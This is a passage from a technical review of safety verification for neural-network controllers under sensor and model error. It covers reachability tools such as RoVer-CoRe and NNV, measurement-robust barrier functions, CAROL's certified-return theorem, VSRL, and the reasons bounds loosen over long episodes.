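A lower H gives a lower V, so the method may call a safe state unsafe but never the reverse.

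The example is a lunar rover that travels in the dark at 1 metre per second. The error in its position estimate grows by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and the error in its heading estimate grows by up to 0.02 radians per second. Turning on its headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

Lin and colleagues tested a conventional planning controller, whose commands they stored on a grid, and a neural network trained to imitate it. The grid has 100 points for each of the three state components and for time, or 100 million in all. The verifier took about 30 minutes to bound the controller over the whole grid, and solving for V took another 20 seconds. The neural controller had larger unsafe sets than the planning controller, partly because it imitates imperfectly and partly because the verifier's bounds are loose.

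They also tested whether random simulation could replace the analysis. For every grid state, they ran 10,000 simulations with random errors and recorded the smallest distance to an obstacle. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found. More simulations would probably have changed little, because the results had already settled after a tenth of the runs. Random errors tend to cancel out, while a collision may require them to push in the same direction for some time. For example, if an accident needs ten errors in a row from the worst tenth of the range, it happens once in ten billion runs.

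Finally, they used the results to decide when the rover should switch on its lights. For every state, they computed how long the rover could drive in the dark before it might reach a position where even perfect estimates would not prevent a collision. The resulting schedule keeps the rover safe without leaving the lights on all the time.

### The missing disturbance in the tests

RoVer-CoRe includes a disturbance d in its theory, but the equations of motion for the aircraft and the rover omit it, so both vehicles respond to each command exactly as expected. The results therefore certify safety under perceptual error with known dynamics, although the method can certify safety under both kinds of error at once.

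Adding a disturbance would often need little extra computing. If a crosswind could push the aircraft sideways at up to w metres per second, we would subtract another w · |∂V/∂p| from the exact solution for H. The same change would work for the rover, and the 30-minute calculation of controller bounds would stay the same because it doesn't involve the vehicle's motion. The set of provably safe states would shrink, but we would need the full calculation to find out by how much.

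### Grid values against propagated sets

Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that propagates sets, on a neural controller for a rover near a single round obstacle. They allowed errors of up to 0.5 metres in each position and 0.1 radians in heading. NNV started from the obstacle and propagated sets backwards in time. The table shows how much of the state space each tool could not prove safe.

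| Horizon (seconds) | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Size of NNV's set relative to RoVer-CoRe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 4.1% | 1.86 times |
| 1.0 | 3.2% | 7.6% | 2.38 times |
| 1.5 | 4.6% | 12.9% | 2.79 times |
| 2.0 | 6.6% | 20.8% | 3.15 times |
| 2.5 | 9.2% | 29.1% | 3.17 times |

NNV encloses its set in a new box at every step, and the extra space carries over to the next step, so the error grows with time. RoVer-CoRe stores a value at each grid point, so it doesn't need boxes. NNV can avoid them by following each piece of the set separately. In that mode, its set was still 2.04 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's at one second, and the number of pieces then grew too fast for NNV to continue.

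RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a GPU, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 CPU cores. The comparison used only three state components, few enough for a grid to be practical. A grid with 100 points per component would be infeasible for the 270-component space station model.

A grid solution also has numerical errors, since it computes V only at grid points and approximates the gradient between them. A strict proof would need a bound on these errors or a safety margin large enough to cover them.

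### Barrier functions

A barrier function lets a controller stay safe without computing reachable sets during the run. It is a function b(x) that is zero or positive exactly on the safe states. The controller may let b fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so b never becomes negative. For a system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the command must satisfy

∇b · f(x) + ∇b · g(x)u ≥ −κ(b(x)),

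where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. A safety filter checks the command of the original policy and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest command that meets the condition. The guarantee therefore applies to the policy together with its filter.

This condition requires the true state. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, describe the measurement-robust version that Dean and colleagues introduced in 2021, which evaluates the condition at the estimated state x̂ and adds a margin:

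∇b · f(x̂) + ∇b · g(x̂)u − (m₁ + m₂‖u‖) ≥ −κ(b(x̂)).

The margins m₁ and m₂ equal the largest possible estimation error multiplied by bounds on how fast the terms of the condition change with the state.

For the robot near the stairs, let b be its distance from the edge and κ(b) = 0.5b, so its speed in metres per second may be at most half the distance in metres. If the sensor error is at most 0.2 metres and the reading is 2.2 metres, the measurement-robust condition allows 0.5 × (2.2 − 0.2) = 1 metre per second, which is safe even if the robot is only 2 metres away.

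Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. If m₂ is at least as large as ‖∇b · g(x̂)‖, a stronger command adds at least as much to the margin as it gains in safety. The best choice is then u = 0, which works only if the system is safe enough without control. The margin grows this fast when the controller cannot tell which command would help. If a robot is heading straight for a pillar and can't tell whether to pass on the left or the right, steering harder may make things worse.

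Lin and colleagues describe two variants from 2025. Nanayakkara and colleagues add a term for estimation error that doesn't need a limit fixed in advance, and Das and colleagues adjust the term during the run to make the condition less conservative and easier to satisfy. Lin and colleagues say it is still hard to find a suitable barrier function and to ensure that a safe command always exists.

Both variants, as Lin and colleagues describe them, handle errors in the estimated state but include no disturbance in the equations of motion. Neither does ATOM-CBF, the method of Yun and Azizan. A barrier condition can cover model error with another margin. If an unknown disturbance of size at most D adds to ẋ, and the gradient of b never exceeds L, we can subtract LD from the left-hand side of the condition. For an uncertain gain, we can limit the command instead. If the floor may carry the robot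 up to 20% faster than commanded, the robot must command at most 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 metres per second to stay within the limit of 1. The extra margin makes it more likely that no command satisfies the condition.

### Where the limits on camera error come from

All these proofs need a limit on the perceptual error, which is hard to establish for a camera. A perception contract defines which estimates the perception system may produce in each true state. One part of the proof shows that the controller is safe for every estimate the contract allows, and can include disturbances. The other part must show that the real perception system satisfies the contract. RoVer-CoRe's box of errors is a simple contract, and the evidence that the perception system satisfies it comes from test images.

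Yun and Azizan point out the same weakness in a 2022 method by Hsieh and colleagues. The method verifies the controller using a simpler abstraction in place of the perception system, but the evidence that this abstraction matches the real camera is only experimental.

Contracts separate perception from the dynamics, so a new floor surface doesn't automatically require new camera tests. But the two can change together. Water on a warehouse floor makes the robot slip and also reflects light into the camera, so engineers would have to check the contract on wet floors too.

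Another approach replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images from the aircraft's position and heading. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) uses such a generator for the taxiing task. Two more inputs represent changes in the surroundings, and the images have only 8 × 16 grey pixels to keep verification manageable. The generator and controller are joined into a single network with a few inputs, which verifiers can handle. The guarantee covers every image the generator can produce, but real cameras may produce others. The model of the aircraft's motion includes no disturbance.

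ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also report that earlier methods could verify only a smaller area when the controller acted more often, although frequent corrections normally improve control. More actions in the same time mean more steps at which the approximation error can grow. Their method treats the controller as acting continuously. It divides the states into cells, approximates the network by a linear function in each, and adds enough uncertainty to cover the difference between the network and the approximation. It then builds a graph of which cells the aircraft can move to from each cell, allowing proofs for runs of unlimited length.

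ATOM-CBF tries to handle images unlike those in the training data. It computes an uncertainty score for each new image and multiplies the score by the largest ratio of error to score found in earlier tests to get an error margin. If that ratio was 0.1 metres per unit of score, an image with a score of 4 gets a margin of 0.4 metres. The error on new images is not guaranteed to stay within this ratio, and Yun and Azizan claim only empirical assurances of safety.

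### From reachable sets to returns

Reachable sets also give a lower bound on the return if the reward is a known function r(s, a) of the state and the action. If Rₜ contains every possible pair of state and action at step t, the return of every run is at least

Σ γᵗ · min over (s, a) in Rₜ of r(s, a).

This is stronger than a bound on the expected return because it holds for every run. Suppose the cart with the 0.3-metre sensor error earns 1 minus its distance from the centre at each of ten steps. Its distance is at most 0.5, 0.46 and 0.452 at the first three steps, and the limits for all ten steps add up to about 4.56, so its return is at least about 5.44. Here the bound is exact, because a single run can reach the limit at every step.

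In other cases the bound is loose because it combines the worst moments of different runs. For example, suppose a robot alternates between its dock, where it earns 1, and an aisle, where it earns 0. Every run of ten steps earns 5, wherever it starts. But if we don't know where it starts, each reachable set contains both places, so the formula gives 0. To avoid this, we can make the reward collected so far part of the state, which keeps each total attached to the run that earned it. This adds a state component, which would make the rover's grid 100 times larger.

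Papers on reachability seldom report a return, mainly because they check a different property. Everett and colleagues, for example, check whether the system avoids forbidden sets and ends in a goal set. The result already certifies the return if the only reward is 1 for a successful run. Most of the controllers in these papers also imitate conventional ones or follow a fixed formula, so they have no training reward for a certificate to bound. CAROL, by contrast, was built for reinforcement learning and uses set propagation to bound the reward.

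## Has anyone certified the return of a neural policy with an imperfect model?

Yes, but the existing certificates hold only over short horizons and only for a model whose error engineers can measure. CAROL, a 2023 framework by Yang and colleagues, bounds the return of a neural policy that receives false readings, using a learned and therefore slightly wrong model of the environment. It is the closest published method we know of to a joint certificate on return. Whether it counts as one depends on what the allowance for model error represents.

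### One step of the calculation

CAROL trains a neural network E on recorded transitions to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. It then propagates boxes of possible values through the policy and this model, as in reachability analysis. Computer scientists call this abstract interpretation. The calculation starts from one known state and a total reward of zero, and each step has five parts:

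1. Widen the box of true states by every error the adversary may add, which gives a box of possible readings.
2. Pass the readings through the policy to get a box of possible actions.
3. Pass the true states and the actions through the model to get a box of next states and a range of rewards.
4. Widen both results by ε_E, the allowance for model error.
5. Add the lowest reward in the range to the total.

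Sensor error enters in the first part and model error in the fourth. The next step starts from the widened box of next states, so model error at one step also widens the range of readings, and therefore of actions, at the next.

To handle randomness, CAROL samples a starting state and all the noise for one run, computes the worst return for that sample, and averages the results over many samples. This requires the noise to have the same distribution in every state. For example, a gust of wind must be as likely to push the robot in one place as in another.

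CAROL finds the worst case separately for each draw of the noise, so its bound holds even against an adversary who knows all the noise in advance. The bound therefore also covers an adversary who reacts to events as they happen, although Yang and colleagues define their adversary as a fixed function of the state.

### A two-step example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an example in which the state is a single number s. The policy sets the action a equal to its reading of s, the next state is s + a plus random noise with mean zero, and the reward at each step is s + a. The run starts at s = 1 and lasts two steps.

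Without errors, the first action is 1 and the first reward is 2. The second state is then 2 on average, so the second reward is 4 and the expected return is 6. If each reading may be off by up to 0.5, the first action may be only 0.5, which gives a reward of 1.5 and a second state of 1.5. The second reading may then be as low as 1, which gives a second reward of 2.5 and a certified return of 4.

We can extend the example by allowing a model error of up to 0.25 in each new state. We calculated the last two rows of the table, which are not in the paper.

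| Errors | Lowest first reward | Second state | Lowest second reward | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Readings only | 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Model only | 2 | 1.75 to 2.25 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.25 to 2.75 | 2 | 3.5 |

The joint loss of 2.5 is the sum of the separate losses, 2 and 0.5, because the model error here adds to the state and, unlike the cart's uncertain gain, never multiplies the sensor error. The table's figures are for a known reward function. CAROL also learns the reward, and an error of up to 0.25 in each of the two predicted rewards would lower the certified return to 3.

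All these bounds are exact because one adversary can produce all the lowest values in the same run. This is unusual, and it happens here because the policy moves the state further from zero, so a low state and a low action occur together. Most useful controllers correct deviations instead, and plain boxes then lose the link between state and action, as they did for the cart.

### What the theorem guarantees

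Let R be the expected return under the worst allowed adversary, and let R̂ be the average that CAROL computes from N draws. The soundness theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − √( Var / (δN) ) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) · C,

where Var is the variance of the computed worst-case returns between draws, T is the number of steps, and δ_E is the probability that the model's error exceeds ε_E at a given step.

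The first deduction covers sampling error. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance but is often loose. With 25 draws and 95% confidence, the deduction is about 0.89 standard deviations. Lowering it to 0.1 standard deviations would take 2,000 draws.

The second deduction covers runs in which the model's error exceeds ε_E. If the error stays within ε_E with probability 1 − δ_E at every step, it does so for the whole run with probability at least (1 − δ_E)ᵀ, and the boxes then contain the true states. In any other run, the computed worst case may be too high, but by no more than C.

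For δ_E = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the factor in front of C is 0.41 after 5 steps, 0.65 after 10 and 0.88 after 20. Keeping it below 0.01 over 1,000 steps would require a δ_E of about 0.00001. Engineers can lower δ_E by choosing a larger ε_E, but this widens every box.

The constant C depends on d_E, the largest possible model error, and on three Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. With L_r for the reward, L_π for the policy and L_E for the model, the theorem uses

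C = L_r (1 + L_π) · d_E · G, where g = L_E L_π and G is the sum of 1 + g + … + gᵗ⁻¹ over t = 1, …, T − 1.

In the two-step example, L_r, L_π and G are all 1. If the model could be wrong by as much as d_E = 1, C would be 2. With δ_E = 0.1, the factor for two steps is 0.19, so the deduction is 0.38. This lowers the guarantee from 3.5 to 3.12, before any allowance for sampling error.

For longer runs, the published formula appears to make C too small. An error in the state changes the next state both directly and through the policy's action, but g accounts only for the effect through the action. In the two-step example, each new state is s + a = 2s, so an error in the state doubles at every step. But L_E and L_π are both 1, so g = 1, which would mean the error never grows. Replacing g with L_E(1 + L_π) corrects this part of the proof. For a ten-step run, this raises G from 45 to 1,013.

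The theorem also needs d_E to be finite. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so even a small mismatch between the model's noise level and the true one allows errors of any size in rare draws. Cutting off the noise at some large value would make d_E finite but add another small probability of failure.

Yang and colleagues also give a version for discrete states and actions in a deterministic environment. They replace C in the proof with the whole range of possible returns. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the certified return is then at most T × (1 − δ_E)ᵀ. With δ_E = 0.1, this is below 3.5 for any episode length.

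### How CAROL trains its policies

CAROL also uses the worst-case calculation during training. It adds a penalty to the ordinary objective, which rewards a high return, when the gap between the normal return and the computed worst case exceeds a limit Δ. The penalty's weight rises while the gap is too large and falls once it is small enough. The allowed sensor error starts near zero and grows slowly, because a large error early in training would make the boxes too wide to guide learning.

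In the experiments, this penalty covers only one step at a time, while the certificate has to cover many. Training alternates between improving the model and the policy. Handling boxes makes each training step take about twice as long.

Yang and colleagues claim that training converges to a policy that passes the check, citing a standard argument from constrained optimisation. Such arguments usually require conditions that neural networks don't satisfy. If training fails, the check returns a poor bound, but the bound is still sound. The same check works for policies trained in other ways.

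### Short certificates and long episodes

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated walking robots, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The adversary could change every number in the observation by up to a fixed radius. During training, this radius was 0.075 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 for the other two. The main certified results use a radius of 1/255 (about 0.004), which is 13 to 19 times smaller than in training, because Yang and colleagues found it hard to compute tight bounds over many steps.

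Even at this radius, CAROL could no longer certify a good return for two of the robots, Ant at a horizon of 10 steps and HalfCheetah at 20. A full episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues blame the accumulated effect of the worst attack at every step and the looseness of the boxes, and add that Ant is especially hard because its state has many components. They used CROWN for the final check because its linear bounds are tighter than the plain boxes used in training.

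They also repeated the tests with ε_E set to zero, as if the model were perfect. The certified returns rose, and the bounds for Walker2d stayed reasonable over longer horizons, but the general trend hardly changed. So model error doesn't seem to be the main reason for the short horizons in most of these tests, and better verification would probably help more than better models.

The policies did much better in full episodes against an actual attack. The attack, called MAD, gives the policy false readings that change its action as much as possible, here using the larger training radius. The table compares CAROL with MBPO, the ordinary learning algorithm that CAROL is built on. Each figure is the average reward over 100 episodes.

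| Robot | MBPO, no attack | MBPO, attacked | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 | 2,874 | 3,290 | 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 | 406 | 5,697 | 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 2,315 | 5,822 | 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,617 | 3,784 | 3,774 |

For Ant, the attack reduced MBPO's reward by 90% and CAROL's by only 6%. These episodes were up to 100 times as long as the horizon at which Ant's certificate had already failed, and the false readings could be 13 times larger. The low certified returns therefore don't mean the policies are fragile. But MAD is only one attack, and a stronger one might do more damage. CAROL's results for HalfCheetah also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 2,400 even without an attack.

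Two other robust training methods, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, also performed well under attack, and SA-PPO had a higher return than CAROL on Walker2d. Both protect each step separately. To compare certified returns fairly, Yang and colleagues trained five more models on data from random policies and used them to certify all the methods. CAROL's certified returns were consistently better than those of the other methods, and only slightly worse than its certified returns with the model from its own training.

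The certified returns in the paper are averages, R̂, over 25 starting states, before the theorem's two deductions. The first would subtract 0.89 standard deviations at 95% confidence. The second would subtract 0.65 times C at a horizon of 10, but the paper gives no value of C for these robots. The plotted figures are therefore estimates of the worst case within the model's error limit rather than complete guarantees for the simulator.

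### Where the model's error limit comes from

Yang and colleagues set aside 20% of their recorded transitions as test data and chose ε_E so that the model met the limit with probability 0.9. But the theorem assumes that the model meets the limit with probability 0.9 in every state and for every action. A model can meet the limit that often on average over the test data and still almost always miss it for some states and actions.

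An attack on the sensors can exploit states where the model is inaccurate. Suppose a model predicts a walking robot well while it is upright but badly when it is about to fall. If 90% of the data come from upright walking, the test may still give δ_E = 0.1. False readings can make the robot stumble, and from then on the model's error may exceed its limit at every step. The factor (1 − δ_E)ᵀ then no longer applies, because the probability of exceeding the limit in these states is close to 1.

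This problem especially affects the five separate models because random policies rarely walk well, so the models' test data may cover few of the states that a trained robot visits. Collecting data while the robot is under attack would help, but no finite set of test runs covers every state that another attack might reach.

### Is it a joint certificate?

The calculation handles model error and false readings together. Suppose ε_E is a true limit on the model's error, so that δ_E = 0. Then any environment whose next state and reward always lie within ε_E of the model's prediction, for the same action and noise, stays inside the boxes. This holds even if the environment changes from step to step and one opponent controls both those changes and the false readings. The second deduction is then zero, and only sampling error remains.

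Yang and colleagues make a narrower claim because they assume one true environment, and ε_E measures how far the learned model is from it. They leave certificates for disturbed or uncertain dynamics to future work. If a robot is trained and tested on a dry floor, ε_E describes the model's error on that floor, and the experiments don't show that the error on a wet floor would stay within it.

We can cover a range of floors by adding an allowance for the floor to the allowance for model error. If a change of floor moves the robot's next position by at most w from where it would be on the dry floor, a ball of radius ε_E + w around the model's prediction covers both errors. The error of 0.25 in the two-step example could consist of 0.05 for imperfect learning and 0.20 for an unknown floor. The only other change to the proof is that d_E must also grow by w. If the floor affects the reward directly,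 the range of rewards needs a larger allowance too.

With this change, we think CAROL gives a joint certificate on return. No one has tested it in that form. Its bounds already become useless within 20 steps for two of the four robots, and a larger ball would shorten the useful horizon further.

The ball works well for small errors that occur at every step, such as a slightly wrong gain, which total variation handles badly. It is less suited to rare, large faults. To cover a wheel that slips by half a metre once in 1,000 moves, engineers would have to either widen every box by half a metre or include the fault in δ_E. Including it in δ_E is sound if the probability of a slip is at most 0.001 at every step, whatever happened before.

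CAROL assumes that the distribution of the noise does not depend on the state. Vibration that grows with speed violates this assumption, but if the extra vibration has a known limit, the ball can cover it as if it were model error. The only noise the method cannot handle is noise that depends on the state and has no known limit.

The boxes show where the robot might go, but they don't always prove safety. Each set of boxes covers one sampled starting state and one draw of noise, and an accident may happen in a draw outside the sample. If the environment has no random noise and ε_E is a true limit, the boxes do prove safety for the run from that starting state. To cover a region of starting states, the calculation would have to begin with a box that contains them all.

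### Later work with learned models

We know of no later paper that certifies a return under both kinds of error, though one may exist. The closest later papers each address only part of the problem.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train neural controllers and prove that no unsafe state is reachable within K steps. The dynamics model is also a neural network, so a verifier can treat several steps of controller and environment as one deep network. Their method, VSRL, first trains the controller until one step is provably safe, then two, and so on. It records regions that came close to failure and keeps training on them, so that training for later steps doesn't undo safety at earlier ones. To save memory, it splits long horizons into stretches and uses the box that bounds the reachable states at the end of one stretch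 as the starting set for the next.

If the proof fails for some starting states, VSRL trains extra controllers for those states. The robot's starting state determines which controller it uses. The table compares VSRL with the best result among five other safe-learning methods, none of which trains controllers for this kind of proof.

| Task | Steps proven safe: VSRL | Steps proven safe: best other | Average reward: VSRL | Average reward: best other |
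|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The long horizons suggest that it helps to train with bounds over many steps, which CAROL did not do in its experiments. The comparison with CAROL is rough because the tasks differ and VSRL has no sensor error. VSRL treats the network that represents the dynamics as exact, so its proofs do not cover the difference between that network and a real vehicle. The rewards in the table are averages over 10 test episodes and are not guaranteed.

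Both errors would enter VSRL's calculation in the same places as in CAROL's. The verifier would widen the box before passing it to the controller and again after the dynamics network. This would shorten the horizons, but the paper gives no results that could be used to estimate by how much.

Zhi and colleagues use reward martingales, which don't follow boxes through time and so avoid the gradual widening that limits CAROL. But their method covers only random sensor noise and a known transition rule, and they leave random dynamics to future work.

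Research on safe learning has produced bounds on how much model error can change the return. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) compares the total reward under a learned model and under the true dynamics by running both with the same sequence of noise, much as CAROL's proof does. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) relates such differences to the model's uncertainty, summed along the policy's path. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty covers its error.

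CAROL uses a single limit on model error, ε_E, for all states, so it would benefit from adding up uncertainty along the path. A model is usually accurate in states where it was trained on plenty of data, and a limit that varied with the state would keep the boxes small there. It would also widen the boxes in poorly known states, where an attacker might lead the robot and where a limit based on average error is least reliable.

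## Why do joint bounds loosen as the episode gets longer?

Joint bounds loosen because every step adds new errors, and the policy and its environment may magnify the old ones. Part of the loosening is real, since the worst possible runs get worse with time. The rest comes from how the bound is calculated, and a better method can remove some of it.

### How errors build up

Compare two runs from the same start. In the nominal run the sensor is exact and the model is right, while in the other run both may be wrong. Let r(t) be the largest possible distance between the two states after t steps. Three things contribute to the distance at the next step:

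- The closed loop, which is the policy and the environment acting together, stretches the existing distance by a factor of at most a.
- An observation error of at most ε changes the action, which moves the next state by at most kε. Here k is how strongly the policy responds to its reading, multiplied by how strongly the state responds to the action.
- The error in the dynamics moves the next state by at most w.

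Adding them gives

r(t + 1) ≤ a·r(t) + kε + w.

If r(0) = 0 and a is not 1, repeating this step t times gives

r(t) ≤ (kε + w) · (aᵗ − 1)/(a − 1).

For a = 1, the bound is simply t(kε + w). The table uses kε = 0.01 and w = 0.01.

| Stretch factor a | Both errors, 10 steps | One error, 50 steps | Both errors, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | 11.6 | 23.3 |

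When a is below 1, old errors shrink as new ones are added, and the radius never exceeds (kε + w)/(1 − a), which is 0.2 in the first row. When a is above 1, the radius grows exponentially, and better sensors and models keep the bound useful only a little longer. For example, if a bound is useful only while the radius is below 1, then with a = 1.1 it is useful for 18 steps, and making both errors ten times smaller extends this only to 41.

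### When the model error changes the growth rate

In the table, having two errors instead of one only doubles the radius, because a is the same in both cases. But an uncertain model can also change a.

Suppose a robot has to stay at a target point, and its nominal loop has a = 0.95. On a slippery floor, a may be as high as 1.02. Each reading error moves the robot by up to 0.01, and there is no other disturbance. If the sensor is exact and the robot starts at the target, it stays there on any floor. With sensor error on the nominal floor, the radius stays below 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. With the same sensor error on the slippery floor, the radius can reach about 26 after 200 steps. As with the cart whose gain was unknown, the large radius comes from the two errors acting together, but here it keeps growing without limit as the episode gets longer.

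When *a* is close to 1, a small change in it can change the radius a lot. If engineers could show that *a* is at most 0.98 on every floor, the radius would stay below 0.5 however long the run.

### From distance to lost return

If the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance, the reward at step t falls by at most L·r(t). The return therefore falls by at most

L · Σ γᵗ r(t).

If the reward also depends on the action, the bound needs a similar term for the change in action.

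Suppose an undiscounted episode lasts 50 steps, the nominal run earns 1 at every step, no step can earn less than 0, and L = 1. With both errors from the table and a = 0.9, the deduction is 8 and the certified return is 42. With a = 1.1, the deduction is 223 and the certified return is −173. The second bound is sound but useless, because every run earns at least 0.

The formula errs by continuing to subtract reward for distance after the reward has reached its minimum. Replacing any negative reward in the sum with 0 fixes this and raises the certified return to 12.6. All of that return comes from the first 19 steps, so the bound would still be 12.6 for an episode of 1,000 steps. CAROL's box-based bounds became poor just as early for two of its robots.

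Discounting keeps the total loss finite if γa is below 1. For an endless episode, the loss is then at most

L(kε + w)γ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γa)).

With a = 1.1 and γ = 0.8, this is 0.67 out of a nominal return of 5. With γ = 0.9 it is 18, more than the nominal return of 10, and with γ = 0.99 the sum grows without limit.

### Real growth and growth from the method

The robot can actually reach the radius of 26 if its motion follows s′ = 1.02s + e, where s is its distance from the target. A constant error of e = 0.01 would drive it that far in 200 steps. A better proof could not lower the bound in that case, so engineers would have to improve the sensor, the policy or their knowledge of the floor.

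The best evidence that a bound is tight is an actual run that comes close to it. Lin and colleagues get such runs directly when they can solve their equation exactly, because the solution also gives the worst sequence of errors. If nobody can find a run near the bound, the method may have made the bound loose, or the search may have missed the worst run.

Bounds are loose partly because they use the same factor a for every state. If the loop multiplies distances by 1.1 in some states and by 0.8 in others, and a run alternates between the two, errors shrink by 12% every two steps. A calculation that uses 1.1 everywhere predicts that they grow by 21% instead.

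Bounds also loosen when the calculation loses the link between state and action. For the cart with the 0.3-metre sensor error, a is 0.2 if the calculation accounts for how the command depends on the position, and 2.2 if it allows any command at any position. Jafarpour and colleagues preserve part of this link by looking at one side of the box at a time. Only states on a side can push that side outwards, so the bounds on the command need to cover only those states. The tightest version of their method runs the network verifier once for every state component at each time step, while the other two versions run it only once.

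### The wrapping effect

The shape of the computed set can also make it grow. Reachability tools usually compute each step's set from the previous one, as the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes. If the sets are axis-aligned boxes and the true set is tilted, each new box has corners that contain no reachable states, but the next step still treats those corners as possible states.

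Suppose the state has two components, the initial set is an upright square, and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin. If the method encloses the rotated box in a new upright box at each step, the box becomes √2 times as wide each time. After eight steps the true set has made a full turn and is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

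The effect can also make a stable system look unstable. If each step also shrinks the state to 80% of its size, all errors shrink toward zero, but the boxes still grow by 13% per step, since 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13. After 50 steps they are about 480 times as wide as at the start. Lin and colleagues attribute the growing gap between NNV's sets and their own to wrapping.

Shapes with more sides fit a tilted set better. When Everett and colleagues compared sets with 4, 8 and 35 sides, more sides gave smaller sets, but computing time grew in proportion to the number of sides.

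### One unknown value treated as many

Many calculations let each error take its worst value at every step, even when the cause of the error stays the same. Suppose a robot makes ten moves of 1 metre away from its dock and ten moves back, without checking its position. Depending on the floor's friction, each move carries it between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. If the friction is the same throughout, the robot arrives exactly at the dock, because the error on the way back cancels the error on the way out. If the friction can change at every move, the robot may travel 11 metres out and only 9 back, so the bound on its final distance from the dock is 2 metres. For a trip twice as long, the bound would be 4 metres.

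Feedback doesn't always remove this gap. Suppose a feedback loop overshoots, so that s′ = −0.5s + d, where d is an unknown push of at most 0.1 in either direction. If the state starts at 0, a constant push never moves it farther than 0.1 from 0, but a push that changes sign at every step can move it arbitrarily close to 0.2 away.

The certificates of Everett and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues both let errors vary freely over time. For the lunar rover, the position error may therefore jump from one end of its range to the other at any moment. In practice, a position estimate usually drifts gradually, so some unsafe states in their results may be reachable only through jumps that wouldn't happen.

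If the floor may really change during the run, however, the 2-metre bound is the correct one.

### Splitting the sets

Everett and colleagues got tighter sets by splitting the starting set into cells, but the computation time grows with the number of cells. For their quadrotor, 16 cells took about 16 times as long as one.

Splitting the starting set into cells does not reduce errors that enter at later steps. A starting radius of r(0) adds aᵗ·r(0) to the bound after t steps. With a = 1.1, r(0) = 1 and both errors from the table, the radius after 50 steps is about 141. Cells one tenth as wide reduce it to 35, but more cells cannot bring it below 23 unless they also lower the estimates of a or k. Everett and colleagues reported a large improvement from 16 cells, but their system had no noise.

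Sets can be split repeatedly during the run, but cutting every set in two at each step produces over a million sets after 20 steps. Splitting works better when the unknown is constant. For the robot that returns to its dock, splitting friction into ten narrow ranges reduces the bound from 2 metres to 0.2 metres. With four unknown constants, however, ten ranges for each would require 10,000 separate calculations.

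### Keeping track of each error

Another remedy is to carry the unknown values through the calculation as symbols. If the robot's distance per move is 1 + 0.1z, where z is a fixed unknown between −1 and 1, its position after the outward trip is 10 + z. The return trip subtracts 10 + z, so the result is exactly 0, without any splitting.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use this idea in a program called DiffReach. It describes a set of states by a Taylor model, which in its simplest form is

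c + Az + I,

where c is the centre, z contains the unknown starting values and the time, A is a matrix, and I is a box that covers everything the linear part misses. A rotation turns the matrix A, so the linear part of the set can tilt without a new box around it.

DiffReach leaves out most higher-order terms so that it can run many calculations in parallel on a GPU. Its storage grows with the square of the number of state components, whereas a full set of quadratic terms would grow with the cube. Shen and Chou tested systems with up to 72 components, for which the square is about 5,000 and the cube about 370,000.

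The remainder box I still causes trouble in long runs. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), once it becomes large, the calculation turns into ordinary interval arithmetic and errors accumulate rapidly. The paper uses shrink wrapping, which replaces a Taylor model that has a large remainder with a slightly larger set that the linear part can represent.

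Each error needs a new symbol at every step, so a system with six sensor errors and six disturbances per step would need 2,400 symbols for 200 steps. A program can limit the number by merging old symbols into a box, but this brings back some wrapping. Shen and Chou avoid the problem in their planning task by placing all the uncertainty in the starting state. Their guarantee therefore has no separate term for sensor errors and disturbances that arise during the planned run, though the planner starts from a new measurement each time it replans.

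Neural networks can loosen the bounds further. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If a unit's input may have either sign, an exact calculation has to keep both cases. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this, but its description of the reachable set grows in proportion to the number of such units. To limit this growth, the method can replace the two cases with a triangle that contains both, which makes the set looser.

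An analysis can also cover several time steps together. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls this symbolic analysis and distinguishes it from concrete analysis, which computes a new set after every step. Symbolic analysis loses less information between steps, but its main challenge, according to the paper, is scalability.

### Training a policy that makes errors shrink

The most direct way to keep the radius small is to train a policy for which a is below 1. The loop is then called contracting, because any two runs move closer together.

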